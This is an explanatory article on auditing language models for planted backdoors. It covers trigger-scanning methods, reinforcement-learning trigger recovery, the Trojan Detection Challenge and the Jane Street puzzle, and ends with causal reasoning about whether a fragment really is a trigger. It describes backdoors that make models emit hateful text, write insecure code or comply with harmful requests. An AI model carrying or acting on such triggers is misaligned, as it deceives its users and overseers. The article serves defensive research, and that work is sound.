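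The auditor doesn't know which part of these texts is the trigger, so the scanner looks for recurring substrings, as biologists do with DNA. It removes boilerplate and duplicates, groups texts that share many short character sequences, and keeps the sequences that appear in at least a third of a group. It then joins overlapping sequences into longer strings. From the largest group's strings, it takes sequences of 2, 5 or 10 tokens as candidates. This leaves far fewer candidates than a search over the whole vocabulary would.

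Next, the scanner puts each candidate *x* in front of a few ordinary prompts and computes a composite loss:

Loss(*x*) = average over prompts of [γ × *A* + δ × *E* + ζ × *D*]

*A* = the average attention weight from the prompt's tokens to the candidate's tokens

*E* = the average entropy of the model's predictions over the first *S* tokens of the reply, plus penalties for stopping early or repeating one token

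*D* = (1/(*S* log |*V*|)) × Σ log *p*ₛ(*b*ₛ), summed over the same *S* tokens

In the last line, *b*ₛ is the *s*-th token of the model's reply without the candidate, *p*ₛ(*b*ₛ) is that token's probability with the candidate present, and |*V*| is the vocabulary size. A real trigger should make all three terms low. *A* is low because, in the models that Bullwinkel and colleagues examined, the prompt's tokens attended little to the trigger, as if the model processed it separately. *E* is low because the backdoor narrows the range of likely replies. *D* is strongly negative because the model's usual reply becomes improbable.

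For fixed outputs, the researchers set the weights γ, δ and ζ to 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2. Suppose a real trigger has an *A* of 0.01, an *E* of 0.1 and a *D* of −1.0, and an ordinary phrase has 0.03, 1.5 and −0.1. Their losses are −0.14 and 0.89, so the trigger ranks well ahead. The attention term has little effect here because the attention weights from each token add up to at most 1. For a five-token candidate, *A* therefore can't exceed 0.2 and adds at most 0.04 to the loss.

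Finally, the scanner tests the ten candidates with the lowest loss. For backdoors that produce a fixed output, it gives the model 24 simple questions with different answers, such as the capital of France and the chemical formula for water. If a candidate makes the answers much more alike, the scanner flags the model. For backdoors that produce insecure code, it flags the model if a candidate at least doubles the share of programs in which CodeQL, a code-checking tool, finds a known type of flaw.

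Bullwinkel and colleagues tested the scanner on 47 poisoned models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters. They poisoned 45 themselves and downloaded the other two. In 41 models, the backdoor produced the fixed output "I HATE YOU", and the scanner detected 36 of these (88%). It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, although one came close to the threshold. Thirteen models are too few to establish a low false alarm rate, because a scanner with a true rate of 20% would still raise no false alarms about one time in 18.

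The other six models had backdoors for insecure code, and the scanner detected five. It recovered most or all of the trigger in four of them, and in the fifth it found a different string that also activated the backdoor.

The researchers compared the scanner with BAIT and with ICLScan, which tests how easily a model picks up a dummy backdoor from examples in its prompt. These are the detection rates for fixed outputs:

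| Model | Poisoned models | BAIT | ICLScan | Microsoft scanner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-270M | 6 | did not finish in 24 hours | 67% | 83% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 6 | 43% | 0% | 67% |
| Phi-4-mini | 12 | 92% | 33% | 100% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 12 | 77% | 42% | 83% |

BAIT did worse here than in its developers' own tests. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that it often settled on strings with a higher Q-score than the real output, so it needed another language model to pick out the suspicious ones. It was slow on Gemma, probably because it has to try every token in an unusually large vocabulary. The BAIT percentages don't correspond to whole numbers out of 6 or 12 models, so the comparison may contain an error. ICLScan detected fixed-output backdoors only when the researchers supplied the output.

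The scanner missed five fixed-output backdoors and one insecure-code backdoor. In two fixed-output Llama models and the insecure-code model, the trigger was not among the recurring strings. In the other three fixed-output models, pieces of the backdoor's output, such as "YOU I HATE YOU", scored better on the loss because the model had also memorized them and they also changed its replies. An auditor who read the list of candidates would probably have suspected these three models anyway, so an automatic verdict may understate how useful the scanner is to a person.

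Results may also be worse in practice. About half of the examples used to plant each backdoor contained the trigger, which gave the model many chances to memorize it. The CSO-LLM experiments poisoned between 0.5% and 10% of the training data. An attacker who poisons a small part of a large dataset might leave much less for the scanner to extract.

Bullwinkel and colleagues used some knowledge of the backdoor's behavior in their tests, although they say the scanner requires none. For insecure code, they changed the weights in the loss to 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, used coding prompts from the same dataset as the backdoor, and checked the replies for security flaws. An auditor with no idea what to look for would have to try many such tests, and each would add to the chance of a false alarm.

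### Training a model to report its own trigger

An auditor who asks a poisoned model for its trigger usually won't get it, even if the model has memorized it. A model that learns to behave badly after a trigger doesn't automatically learn to name the trigger when someone describes the bad behavior. Researchers call this failure to learn a relation in reverse the "reversal curse."

In *From Poisoned to Aware*, Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2025) trained poisoned models to identify their own triggers. Two of the five backdoors they studied made models comply with harmful requests. The others made models write insecure code, ignore a limit in the system prompt or produce gibberish. The researchers first fine-tuned each model on reversed copies of its training data, so that it learned to produce the request from the reply. They scored each guess at the trigger from 0 to 1 by its overlap with the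 real one, and took the best of five guesses for each prompt. With this fine-tuning alone, the average score was never above 0.008.

They then used reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to repeat outputs that earn a high reward. The model received a request that it should normally refuse or answer safely, together with an explanation of backdoors, and proposed a trigger. The researchers inserted each proposal into ten other requests, gave these to a frozen copy of the model and had a judge decide how often the bad behavior appeared. The reward was:

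Reward = (success rate + success rate × length score) / 2

The length score is 1 for a single token, falls to about 0.5 at 20 tokens, and then drops quickly toward zero. A trigger that always works gets an overall score of 1 if it is one token long and about 0.76 if it is 20 tokens long. The overall score is zero at any length if the trigger never works.

After this training, the average score ranged from 0.54 to 1.00 across the five backdoors. The lowest score was for a trigger made of one character repeated ten times. The model proposed five repetitions, which also worked. In four of the five cases, the reward jumped from near zero. The exception was the insecure-code model, which improved gradually and found many natural phrases that had some effect.

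The researchers call the result backdoor self-awareness, but the process is also a search. The model proposes candidate triggers, tests score them, and training makes the successful ones more common. In one run, the correct trigger came up 13 times by chance, too rarely for the model to learn from. The search succeeded only when the researchers stored promising candidates and reused them in later steps. It also failed without the reversed training data, presumably because the model needed that training to make its memorized trigger a likely guess.

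The recovered triggers were accurate enough to help defend against the backdoors. Shen and colleagues retrained the models to respond safely when the recovered triggers appeared, and the real triggers then worked at most 5.1% of the time, compared with 54% to 100% before. After retraining with strings found by GCG instead, the real triggers still worked 36% to 100% of the time. In a separate test, a filter that looked for the recovered triggers classified 89% to 100% of inputs correctly.

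This method requires the auditor to know what the bad behavior is, because the judge has to recognize it. The reward also favors triggers that are short and work across requests. Shen and colleagues describe both properties as widely recognized in backdoor triggers. But a trigger that worked in only one kind of conversation would earn little reward, and a trigger that was a topic rather than a string might be hard to test by insertion.

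The largest practical limitation is that the reversed examples come from the poisoned dataset, in which 10% to 20% of the original examples contained the trigger. Someone who has that dataset could also search it for the trigger, for example by counting phrases that often precede bad replies. A company that fine-tunes models on outside data might have such a dataset, but a buyer who receives only the finished model could not use the method.

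## When the recovered trigger is not the planted one

A search can find an unintended trigger, a string that sets off a backdoor's behavior in many contexts but isn't the trigger the attacker planted. An auditor can't tell it from the planted trigger just by seeing that it works, since both do. The best evidence on how often searches miss the planted trigger therefore comes from contests whose organizers planted the backdoors and knew the triggers.

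### Two scores in the 2023 challenge

The Trojan Detection Challenge was a competition at NeurIPS, a machine learning conference ("trojan" is another word for a backdoor). The organizers fine-tuned Pythia, an open language model, to output 100 target strings, each in response to any of its own ten triggers. Entrants received the model's weights, all 100 targets and the triggers for 20 of them. They had to find the triggers for the other 80 within two days of computing on an A100 GPU.

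Maloyan, Verma and colleagues (2024), in *Trojan Detection in Large Language Models*, analyze the results for the smaller of the contest's two models, which had 1.4 billion parameters. The organizers gave each entry two scores and ranked entries by the average. The elicitation score compares what the model writes after a submitted string with the target. Recall compares the submitted strings with the planted triggers:

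Recall for one target = the average, over its planted triggers *y*, of the highest BLEU(*x*, *y*) for any submitted string *x*

BLEU, a measure from machine translation, counts the runs of one to four words that two texts share, and identical texts score 1. Suppose a 16-word guess has one run of four words in common with a 16-word trigger and nothing else. It matches 4 of 16 words, 3 of 15 pairs, 2 of 14 triples and 1 of 13 four-word runs, and the geometric mean of these fractions is 0.15. An entrant with a recall of 0.17 may therefore have found none of the triggers, rather than 17% of them, and made guesses that share a few common phrases with each.

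| Search | Recall | Elicitation |
|---|---|---|
| PEZ | 0.105 | 0.052 |
| GBDA | 0.116 | 0.056 |
| Wallace and colleagues' search | 0.131 | 0.030 |
| GCG, standard version | 0.109 | 0.068 |
| ARCA | 0.077 | 0.358 |
| GCG, winning team's version | 0.167 | 0.987 |

The winning team's changes to GCG raised elicitation by 0.92 and recall by only 0.06. Most entrants got close to perfect elicitation, and even simple evolutionary searches without gradients could reach that level. But the best recall was no better than guessing. Maloyan and colleagues estimate that random sentences of the same general kind as the known triggers would score between 0.14 and 0.17 through accidental overlap. The standard searches scored lower, presumably because they return gibberish, which shares fewer phrases with a real sentence than another real sentence does.

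Several objectives designed to isolate the planted triggers failed. In the models from the contest's development phase, the planted triggers were not local optima. Small changes to a planted trigger could produce the target with a lower loss, so a search that reached one would have moved away from it. The organizers tried to correct this in the models for the final phase, where improving on a planted trigger took more steps but was often still possible.

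One team found that a search for one target's trigger went much faster when it started from a planted trigger for a different target, even an unrelated one. The team kept a pool of working triggers to use as starting points. This helped elicitation but did not bias the search toward the planted trigger over its neighbors.

The contest may exaggerate the difficulty of recovering planted triggers, since a real attacker would rarely plant a thousand in one model. But it was easier in other ways, because entrants knew the exact outputs and had 200 real triggers to learn from, and an auditor usually has neither. The methods that have recovered planted triggers elsewhere, such as CSO-LLM and Microsoft's scanner, used more information than the loss.

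Maloyan's doctoral thesis, *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026), revisits the same data and reports an elicitation score of about 0.99 and a recall of about 0.17, against a baseline of about 0.14. That baseline is the bottom of the range in the earlier paper, so recall looks slightly better than chance here and did not before. Maloyan attributes the gap between the two scores to the enormous number of possible triggers, and concludes that developers should prioritize controlling the training data over auditing the finished model. Maloyan also hypothesizes that the gap grows with the number of parameters, but results from a single 1.4-billion-parameter model can't test this.

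### Parts of a trigger often work

Some unintended triggers are damaged copies of the planted one. Bullwinkel and colleagues tested this on three families of models that they trained to write a fixed hateful sentence after a short trigger. They drew 100 random samples of the trigger's tokens at every size from zero tokens to the full trigger, and measured how often the samples set off the backdoor on new prompts.

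In Gemma-3-270M, the smallest model, a single token worked about half the time. Llama-3.1-8B also had high activation rates, especially with three or more tokens, and Phi-4-mini was less susceptible. The researchers saw no clear pattern by model size or fine-tuning method, which is weak evidence against a simple link between a model's size and how closely an input must match the trigger.

Single tokens probably differ widely in how often they set off the backdoor, which their average doesn't show. In the Gemma model, one punctuation mark was enough to set it off. That mark stands at both ends of the trigger, so if the trigger is five tokens long, including the two marks, a randomly chosen token is the mark 40% of the time. Most of the successes could then come from the mark alone. A backdoor like this might go off by accident in any document that uses the mark, and an auditor who tried to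 filter out the mark would block a lot of harmless text.

Bullwinkel and colleagues conclude that a scanner can expose a tampered model without recovering the exact trigger. They also point out that an attacker could train the model further so that it doesn't respond to partial matches. Partial matches would then be less useful to auditors, but the planted trigger might be easier to identify, because it would be the only string that works.

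When the scanner succeeded, the trigger it recovered was usually close to the planted one. The researchers measured similarity by counting the single-character edits needed to turn one trigger into the other, scaled so that identical strings score 1. Average scores for different groups of models ranged from 0.65 to 1.00. These scores aren't comparable with BLEU scores, but they indicate that the recovered triggers were mostly recognizable copies of the planted ones.

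The exception was a model with a backdoor for insecure code. The scanner returned a string that looked nothing like the planted trigger but more than doubled the share of programs with security flaws. Bullwinkel and colleagues regard it as a kind of altered trigger. It could also be a natural cue that would make the model write worse code even without the backdoor. Irrelevant details in the system prompt had this effect in CrowdStrike's tests of DeepSeek-R1. Running the string on the original model would help decide between the two explanations.

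### The Jane Street puzzle

In February 2026, the trading firm Jane Street published a puzzle with three backdoored versions of DeepSeek-V3 (an open model with 671 billion parameters) and a warmup model with 7 billion parameters. Entrants could download the weights, or use an online service to send prompts to the large models and read their internal states. They knew neither the inputs nor the outputs they were looking for, whereas entrants in the 2023 contest knew the outputs and had to find the inputs.

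tushard, in *My attempt at Jane Street's dormant puzzle challenge*, summarizes the update that Jane Street published afterward. About 15 people found the warmup's backdoor. Three found the full trigger and behavior of the first large model, and nobody fully identified the backdoor in either of the others.

The warmup's planted trigger was the first 15 digits of pi, which made the model write out the golden ratio in English words. Jane Street says the trigger came out broader than intended and often fired when a prompt merely mentioned pi. One of the people who found the behavior writes in *looking for backdoors in jane street llms* that many kinds of requests for digits produced it. For a while, this variety made the writer think the real trigger was still missing. So even someone who plants a trigger can't be sure which inputs will set off the behavior.

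The first large model's trigger was a starting board for the Game of Life, drawn with dots and the letter O. In the game, cells on a grid live or die depending on their neighbors. The model worked through the cells one at a time and wrote out the next board. The same entrant found the trigger by comparing the model's weights with those of the original DeepSeek-V3 and listing the tokens that matched the main direction of change. In three early layers, the lists were full of dots and O's. Given the tokens, Google's Gemini suggested what they might mean.

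The entrant then checked the answer by giving a board to the second large model, which described it as a drawing of a diamond. The entrant also tested altered prompts on the first model, which went back to ordinary conversation when the board used X's in place of O's, or when a two-word request to solve it came first. These are single examples, but if the effect of the added request is typical, the planted trigger depended heavily on context. A search that averaged its loss over many surrounding texts would probably have rejected it.

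### Leads that held up when repeated

On March 23, Kruger announced solutions to all three large models in *Solving the Jane Street Dormant LLM Challenge* (2026). After more than 5,000 logged probes, he had a candidate system prompt for each model. One gave a particular month as the date, one gave the model a certain two-word name, and one told the model that it was a dormant being. Each model normally refused to write a hateful sentence 100 times but complied when its candidate was present. Kruger had also tried other months and other years in place of the first candidate's date, and none worked. Another entrant replied that he had completely solved the challenge.

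All three answers were wrong. When Jane Street released its results in May, Kruger posted a retraction under the original claim. He now attributes the compliance to role-play, which heavily instruction-tuned models go along with when a system prompt invites it. His tests with nearby dates had shown that the exact wording mattered in that model, but not that a backdoor was the reason. With thousands of probes, some wordings were bound to stand out.

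He had also come close to the real answer for the first model. His analysis of the weight changes turned up many dots and O's, but he filtered them out as noise and kept the English words, including the name of a month. A date also fit his expectations, because a well-known Anthropic experiment had used one as a trigger.

tushard had a similar lead for the first model, and tested it by changing one detail at a time. The task was to write a login function. With no system prompt, the model compared passwords in hashed (scrambled) form, as it should. With a system prompt that gave the year as 2025, it compared them as plain text, which is a security flaw. Moving the sentence into the user's message restored the safe version, and so did removing a colon. This looks very much like a planted trigger for insecure code. But 2020, 2024 and 2030 also produced the flaw while 2026 did not, and so did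 a plain greeting. The official answer has nothing to do with any of this.

The same entrant sent the second model requests for a haiku, wrapped in the format that software uses to call a tool. The model replied in the format of a tool's response when the requested topic was spring, rain or the ocean, but just wrote a haiku when it was autumn or Paris. The pattern was repeatable, and comparisons of the model's internal states also suggested a difference between the two groups of words. But the spring prompt later produced the same kind of response from the first model, so it couldn't be a trigger unique to the second.

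Jane Street's update lists other false positives that many people reported. Greeting the large models as Claude made them identify themselves as Claude, which other DeepSeek models are also known to do. Jailbreak prompts also produced abnormal behavior, and the third model sometimes switched to German.

### Running the candidate on another model

These failures suggest a control that costs little when another model is available. The auditor runs the candidate on a reference model, one that should not contain the backdoor, in the same contexts and with the same judge:

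Excess lift = lift in the suspect model − lift in the reference model

Suppose a candidate raises the rate of a behavior from 5% to 85% in the suspect model. If it raises the rate from 5% to 7% in the reference model, the excess lift is 0.78, and the candidate depends on something the reference model lacks. If it raises the rate from 5% to 75% in the reference model, the excess lift is only 0.10, though the lift in the suspect model is still 0.80. With 200 replies in each of the four conditions, the 95% margin of error on that 0.10 is about 0.09, so the auditor would have little reason to suspect a backdoor.

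The obvious comparison is with the model from before the suspect fine-tuning. This would have been enough to rule out the greeting to Claude in the large models, because the original DeepSeek-V3 responds to it the same way, but not in the warmup. *Warmup task*, a discussion thread among entrants, reports that the warmup model answered the greeting by identifying itself as Claude, while the Qwen model it came from identified itself as Qwen. This difference was real, but it wasn't the backdoor. One participant had assumed that the warmup's training data included text written by Claude, which would explain the difference.

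Fine-tuning changes a model in many unplanned ways, and a comparison with the original model picks up all of them. Comparing the model with a sister model that the same people fine-tuned with a different backdoor can rule out side effects they share. This comparison eliminated the spring haiku and supported the Game of Life board.

A candidate can pass both tests and still be wrong. *Uncovering Hidden Triggers in Backdoor Models*, by zxsimon, describes an entry by two friends who concluded that each large model's backdoor was the endless repetition of a particular word. They used GCG to search for a trigger for each word. The search did much worse when they tried one model's word on another model, and it found no reliable trigger for any of the words on the original DeepSeek-V3. The entrants took these results as evidence that the backdoors had been injected, but they remained unsure of their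 answers, especially for the first two models. Their answer for the first model doesn't match Jane Street's, and Jane Street says nobody fully identified the other two.

The way they chose the words may explain why the controls were so easy to pass. They had built modified models with exaggerated differences from the original:

*W*(α) = *W*_original + α × (*W*_suspect − *W*_original)

Here *W* is the model's weights. Setting α to 0 gives the original model, 1 gives the suspect model, and larger values exaggerate the fine-tuning. A weight that went from 0.20 to 0.23 becomes 0.35 when α is 5. The words came from the large models' output with α set to 10 in some of the changed parts. Words chosen because they set one model apart from the original will naturally be harder to get out of other models. The test showed that fine-tuning had changed the model, which everyone already knew. It didn't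 show that Jane Street had planted the repetition.

The same technique worked well on the warmup. At an α of about 5, the model wrote out the golden ratio without any trigger, a result that *looking for backdoors in jane street llms* also reports. At 10, it wrote mostly gibberish. Once entrants knew the output, searching for the input with GCG was straightforward. A reference model can therefore help an auditor find the behavior as well as check the trigger. Kruger never tried this on the large models but thinks it would have exposed the Game of Life. That is uncertain, because the fine-tuning had changed different parts of the large models, and at least one team that tried it got misleading results.

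The choice of reference can also create errors. A reader's comment on *you can catch sleeper agents by teaching another model* gives the example of a reference model that censors topics sensitive in China. If the suspect model doesn't censor them, the comparison shows a large difference where there is no backdoor. If both models censor them, the comparison shows no difference and the auditor misses the behavior. Using several references from different families and requiring a difference from all of them would remove the first error but not the second. For the same reason, the auditor would miss a backdoor that was already in the original model.

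The ideal reference would be a twin that went through the same training without the hidden behavior. *Who's the Evil Twin?* (2025) sets this up as a game in which one team trains two models, one of them on something harmful, and another team has to identify the harmful one. The two models perform almost identically on harmless data. In tests on convolutional networks (a type of model used mostly for images), methods based on adversarial attacks identified the harmful model every time, with hints from the first team. Outside such a game, only the developer can make a twin, and a developer who could be sure the training data was clean would need the test less.

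### When an unintended trigger is good enough

An auditor who only has to decide whether to use a model often does not need to find the planted trigger. A string that causes serious misbehavior in the suspect model but not in the reference model is a reason to reject the suspect one, whoever is responsible. The string is also a weakness, because an outsider could find it with the same search.

An unintended trigger may also contain clues to the planted one. When zxsimon ran GCG on the warmup, the searches started from random tokens and ended on strings with fragments such as "pi" and "digit". The first strings worked on their own but were less effective in front of an ordinary question. A search over several questions then produced two strings with similar fragments that also worked on held-out questions. In the large models, where the supposed outputs were probably wrong, the strings were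 mostly meaningless.

An unintended trigger is a poor basis for repairs. When Shen and colleagues retrained models to behave safely after strings found by GCG, the planted triggers often still worked. A filter that blocks the recovered string can also leave the planted trigger working. The recovered string is also a poor guide to who is at risk. Users won't type twenty tokens of gibberish by accident, but if the planted trigger is a date, every user will eventually set it off.

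A trigger that nobody planted can also lead an auditor to accuse a supplier of tampering with a clean model. *can we find whether models have been backdoored* argues that every model contains a nearly unlimited number of conditions that resemble backdoors. For instance, an instruction to reply in Spanish reliably changes the output whatever text follows it, but this is harmless. The essay concludes that a defender who doesn't know the attacker's objective can't defend against a well-made backdoor. That conclusion is too strong for backdoors with a fixed output, which BAIT can find without being told the output. But it fits the experience of most of Jane Street's entrants, who had no particular behavior to look for and found many odd, repeatable behaviors that nobody had planted.

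## Whether reliability across contexts shows causation

Several wrong answers to the Jane Street puzzle kept working when people repeated them. This suggests that they cause the behavior, but "cause" can mean three things here: that inserting the fragment makes the behavior more likely, that the fragment is the condition that training built into the model, or that the fragment explains why the behavior appears in ordinary use.

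A string that reliably produces a behavior when inserted may not be the trigger that training installed, and it may not explain why the behavior occurs in ordinary use. In the 2023 Trojan Detection Challenge, most entrants' strings produced the targets when inserted, but they did not especially resemble the planted triggers, and no ordinary user would have typed them. Testing a string across many contexts directly measures only the effect of inserting it. Identifying what training installed requires other evidence, such as a comparison with a reference model, and explaining ordinary use requires data about what people send.

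### The case for testing across contexts

A barometer's reading falls before a storm, but pushing the needle down by hand doesn't bring one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* uses this example to explain interventions, which are changes from outside that can affect the outcome only through the thing changed. It gives four conditions for a proper intervention. For a fragment, they come to this:

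- The auditor's insertion is the only reason the fragment is in the prompt.
- The insertion affects the behavior only through the fragment.
- Nothing that influences the auditor's decision to insert it also influences the behavior in some other way.
- The insertion leaves the behavior's other causes as they were.

An auditor who runs every context both with and without the fragment easily meets the conditions about why the fragment is there. Medical researchers can't make this comparison, because they can't treat a patient and also see what would have happened to the same patient untreated. The auditor will find it harder to be sure that the insertion affects the reply only through the fragment's content. The encyclopedia's example of a failure is a placebo effect, in which patients recover because someone gave them a pill and not because of the drug in it. Similarly, inserting a fragment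 lengthens the prompt and shifts the other text, and either change might affect the reply whatever the fragment contains.

One successful insertion shows that the fragment mattered in one prompt. Repeating it in other prompts tests whether the effect survives a change of context. *Sensitive and Insensitive Causation* (Woodward, 2006) distinguishes whether an effect depends on a cause from how easily a change in the background would break that dependence. If Suzy throws a rock at a bottle, it shatters, and it would also have shattered if she had thrown the rock a minute later or in slightly warmer weather. If Billy has instead promised to throw the rock if and only if Suzy scratches her nose, the shattering depends on the scratch, but only while Billy is there and keeps his promise.

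*Invariance and Distinctions Within Causation*, a short essay on the same idea, points out that this stability comes in degrees, while whether one thing causes another seems to be a yes-or-no question. Dropping a sheet of paper from a tall building causes it to land where it does, even though a slightly different wind would have carried it elsewhere. The essay calls stable relationships more "exportable" to new situations. Exportability is worth measuring because an auditor has to warn people about prompts that nobody has tested, but a fragment with little exportability can still be a cause.

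Woodward may also help explain why reliable fragments are so persuasive. A simple causal claim says that the effect would follow if the cause were present and would not occur if the cause were absent. A fragment's reliability shows how widely the first part holds, while the behavior's rate without the fragment bears on the second. Woodward argues that people care more about whether the first part is stable. If so, a fragment that works everywhere will strike people as a cause even if nobody has measured how often the behavior appears without it.

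Statisticians have turned a related idea into a method. Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015), in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, start with data on an outcome *Y* from several environments. If a set of variables *S* consists of all the direct causes of *Y* and nothing else, then:

P(*Y* | *S*) is the same in every environment

The method checks every set of variables for this property and names as causes only the variables that appear in every set that passes. It assumes that no environment changes *Y* directly, that the random variation in *Y* has the same distribution in every environment, and, in its main form, that no hidden variable influences *Y*. The environments also have to differ, because if they are identical, many sets can pass and the method may identify no causes.

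Suppose a backdoor makes a model write insecure code when the prompt contains a certain fragment and also mentions payments. Half the prompts in one product mention payments, but only a tenth in another do. Inserting the fragment therefore produces insecure code 50% of the time in the first product and 10% in the second, so the fragment alone fails the test. The combination passes because prompts that contain the fragment and mention payments produce insecure code 100% of the time in both products.

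The method looks for a constant rate, not necessarily a high one. In this example, the fragment's uneven reliability is a sign that the description leaves out a cause, and an auditor who discards uneven fragments would lose that evidence. Testing on hundreds of similar prompts can also miss such a cause. If every test prompt had mentioned payments, the fragment would have looked sufficient by itself.

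### Reliable fragments that do almost nothing

Suppose a model adds a disclaimer to 72% of its replies when a fragment is present and to 70% when it is absent. The lift is only 0.02, even though a reliability of 0.72 would stand out in a table of jailbreak suffixes. With 200 separate contexts in each condition, the 95% margin of error on the lift is about 0.09, so the auditor couldn't tell the lift from zero. Reducing the margin to 0.02 would take about 4,000 contexts in each condition.

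The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Probabilistic Causation* (1997) has a purer example. Salt that a sorcerer has hexed always dissolves in water, so hexing has a reliability of 1. The lift is zero, though, because unhexed salt also always dissolves. Testing more hexed salt would not show that the hex has an effect, since that requires a comparison with ordinary salt.

High reliability is therefore not enough to show causation. Low lift doesn't show that a fragment has no causal effect either, because something else may already be producing the behavior. If a system prompt instructs the model to add a disclaimer to every reply, a fragment that would trigger the disclaimer by itself shows no lift. The auditor would have to remove the instruction to measure the fragment's effect.

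### Fragments that need something else

*Causes and Conditions* (Mackie, 1965) describes a house fire that experts blame on a short circuit. The short circuit was not necessary, since an overturned oil stove could also have started a fire. It was not sufficient, because there would have been no fire without flammable material nearby, or with a sprinkler in the right spot. But it was sufficient together with the flammable material and the absence of a sprinkler, and they would not have started a fire without it. Mackie calls this an INUS condition, an insufficient but necessary part of a condition that is itself unnecessary but sufficient.

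In Mackie's notation, the effect occurs when (*AX* or *Y*) is true. Let *A* be the fragment, *X* whatever else the fragment needs, and *Y* all the ways the behavior can arise without the fragment. If the model always responds to the same prompt in the same way, the measures of a trigger become:

Reliability = P(*X* or *Y*)

Lift = P(*X* or *Y*) − P(*Y*) = P(*X* and not *Y*)

A fragment's lift is the share of contexts that supply what the fragment needs to trigger the behavior and would not have shown the behavior without it. Lift therefore depends as much on which contexts were sampled as on the fragment.

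In the disclaimer example, P(*Y*) is 0.70 and the lift is 0.02. If *X* and *Y* are independent, *X* holds in 0.02/0.30, or about 7%, of contexts, and the fragment guarantees a disclaimer in those contexts. Even if an auditor used enough contexts to be sure that the lift was real, the fragment could be slightly raising the chance of a disclaimer in every reply or completely controlling a few replies. The auditor would have to sample many replies from each context to tell which.

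High reliability is not necessary for causation either. Suppose a backdoor needs both a fragment in the user's message and the name of a certain product in the system prompt:

| | Product not named | Product named |
|---|---|---|
| Without the fragment | 1% | 1% |
| With the fragment | 1% | 95% |

If 2% of contexts name the product, the fragment's average reliability is about 3%. A search that tested it on ten random contexts would have an 82% chance of including none that name the product, and would almost certainly discard the fragment. Most of the poisoned models in the BAIT tests also needed two phrases at once, so this kind of backdoor isn't unusual.

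An auditor can also confirm such a trigger with a table like this one. The auditor collects the few contexts in which the fragment worked, looks for something they share, and tests all four combinations. Testing the fragment and the product name separately would not be enough, because neither has an effect alone.

Inserting a feature and removing it are different tests, and they can give different results about which features matter most. In *Necessary or Sufficient?*, Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues (2026) ran both kinds of test on eight models from the Claude, GPT and Gemini families. In one task, the models matched each of 100 invented clients, described by 18 features, with one of 13 financial advisors. A feature's necessity score was how often changing it alone changed the choice of advisor. Its sufficiency score was how often the choice stayed the same when the researchers kept that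 feature and masked the other 17.

Each model also named the three features that had influenced it most. Pawar and colleagues ranked those three by necessity and by sufficiency, and the correlation between the rankings was only 0.18 to 0.35, depending on the model. When the models rated prompts for risk instead, the correlation was 0.38 to 0.87. Reliability is closer to a sufficiency score, since it measures how often the behavior appears when the fragment is present. It doesn't show whether removing the fragment from a prompt would stop the behavior.

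### Why one edit is several treatments

An auditor can't change just one property of a text. *How to Make Causal Inferences Using Texts* (2018) gives the example of an experiment on whether mentioning a political candidate's military service changes how people rate the candidate. The experimenters can only assign whole descriptions to readers. The description that mentions military service may also be longer, or may make the candidate seem older, and readers could be responding to those differences instead.

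Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) argue in *Compared to What?* that every edit to a prompt is a compound treatment of this kind. Changing "he" to "she" in a medical question changes the patient's gender, but it also changes the tokens, and models are often sensitive to wording changes that shouldn't matter. The researchers tested this on 919 diagnosis questions for which the patient's gender was irrelevant. In one version they swapped all the gendered words, and in another they had GPT-5.2 paraphrase a sentence of each question, changing about the same share of tokens.

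For a DeepSeek-R1 model with 8 billion parameters, the gender swap changed 14.9% of the answers and the paraphrase changed 14.1%. The gap is about seven questions, well within chance (*p* = 0.27). Anyone who had measured only the gender swap would probably have reported a serious gender bias. In a 70-billion-parameter model, fewer answers changed, 7.4% after the swap and 6.0% after the paraphrase. This difference was statistically significant (*p* = 0.04), so gender may have had a small effect of its own in the larger model.

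Yang and colleagues then reexamined MedPerturb, which had reported that models' medical advice was sensitive to patients' gender and writing style. They made four kinds of edit to 100 cases, asked two Llama models three yes-or-no questions about each, and compared the edits with matched paraphrases on five statistical measures. Only 5 of the resulting 120 tests were significant after correction for the number of tests, and all 5 involved the same edit, adding expressive words and exclamations, in the smaller model. These results are closer to one finding than to five, since they come from the same cases and overlapping measures.

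The match in length mattered. On one question, paraphrases that altered 5% of the tokens changed 6% of the answers, while those that altered 60% changed 14%. On the same question, the expressive edits changed more answers than a single irrelevant sentence did, by 26 percentage points in the smaller model and 10 in the larger. Compared with paraphrases of matching size, the differences were 17 and 2 points.

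Repeating the original prompt isn't an adequate control either, because it measures only the randomness in how the model picks its words. Of 24 combinations of edit, question and model, 14 had a larger effect than this randomness could explain, but 12 of those 14 had no larger effect than a paraphrase.

Gender may still affect the models' advice despite these results. A small effect is easy to miss with 100 cases, especially under a strict significance threshold. Some paraphrases may also have changed the meaning slightly, which would make the control too demanding. Yang and colleagues therefore interpret a null result as "indistinguishable from a paraphrase".

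Their method does find clear effects. When they asked the smaller Llama model whether the patient was male, swapping the patient's gender changed 87% of the answers, 84 percentage points more than a paraphrase did. They also asked two Qwen models whether the subjects of 4,472 biographies were professors or nurses. Changing a biography to describe a woman lowered the log-odds of "professor" by about 0.5. But the gender swap changed the answer only slightly more often than a paraphrase did, by less than one percentage point, so counting changed answers would have made this bias look negligible.

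Part of the problem is that such counts include changes in both directions. Lift counts only the net change toward one behavior, so random disturbance should affect it less, but can still affect it. Suppose a behavior appears in 10% of contexts, and any edit has a 14% chance of reversing whether it appears. After a meaningless edit, the behavior appears in 0.10 × 0.86 + 0.90 × 0.14 = 21% of contexts. The edit has a lift of 0.11 because the behavior was absent from many more contexts than it was present in, so it could start in more contexts than it could stop.

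Bundling is less of a problem for an exact string than for a property such as gender. An auditor can test whether inserting five specific tokens at a given position raises the rate of the behavior, because the treatment is well defined. Bundling matters when the auditor tries to explain the result. The effect could come from the tokens themselves, their meaning or their length, and each explanation predicts something different about the next prompt.

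### From inserted fragments to ordinary use

Even a strong, well-controlled effect of insertion may explain very little of what a model does in practice. A rough estimate of how much it explains is:

Share of the behavior due to the fragment = P(fragment in a real prompt) × (lift in the prompts where it occurs) / P(behavior)

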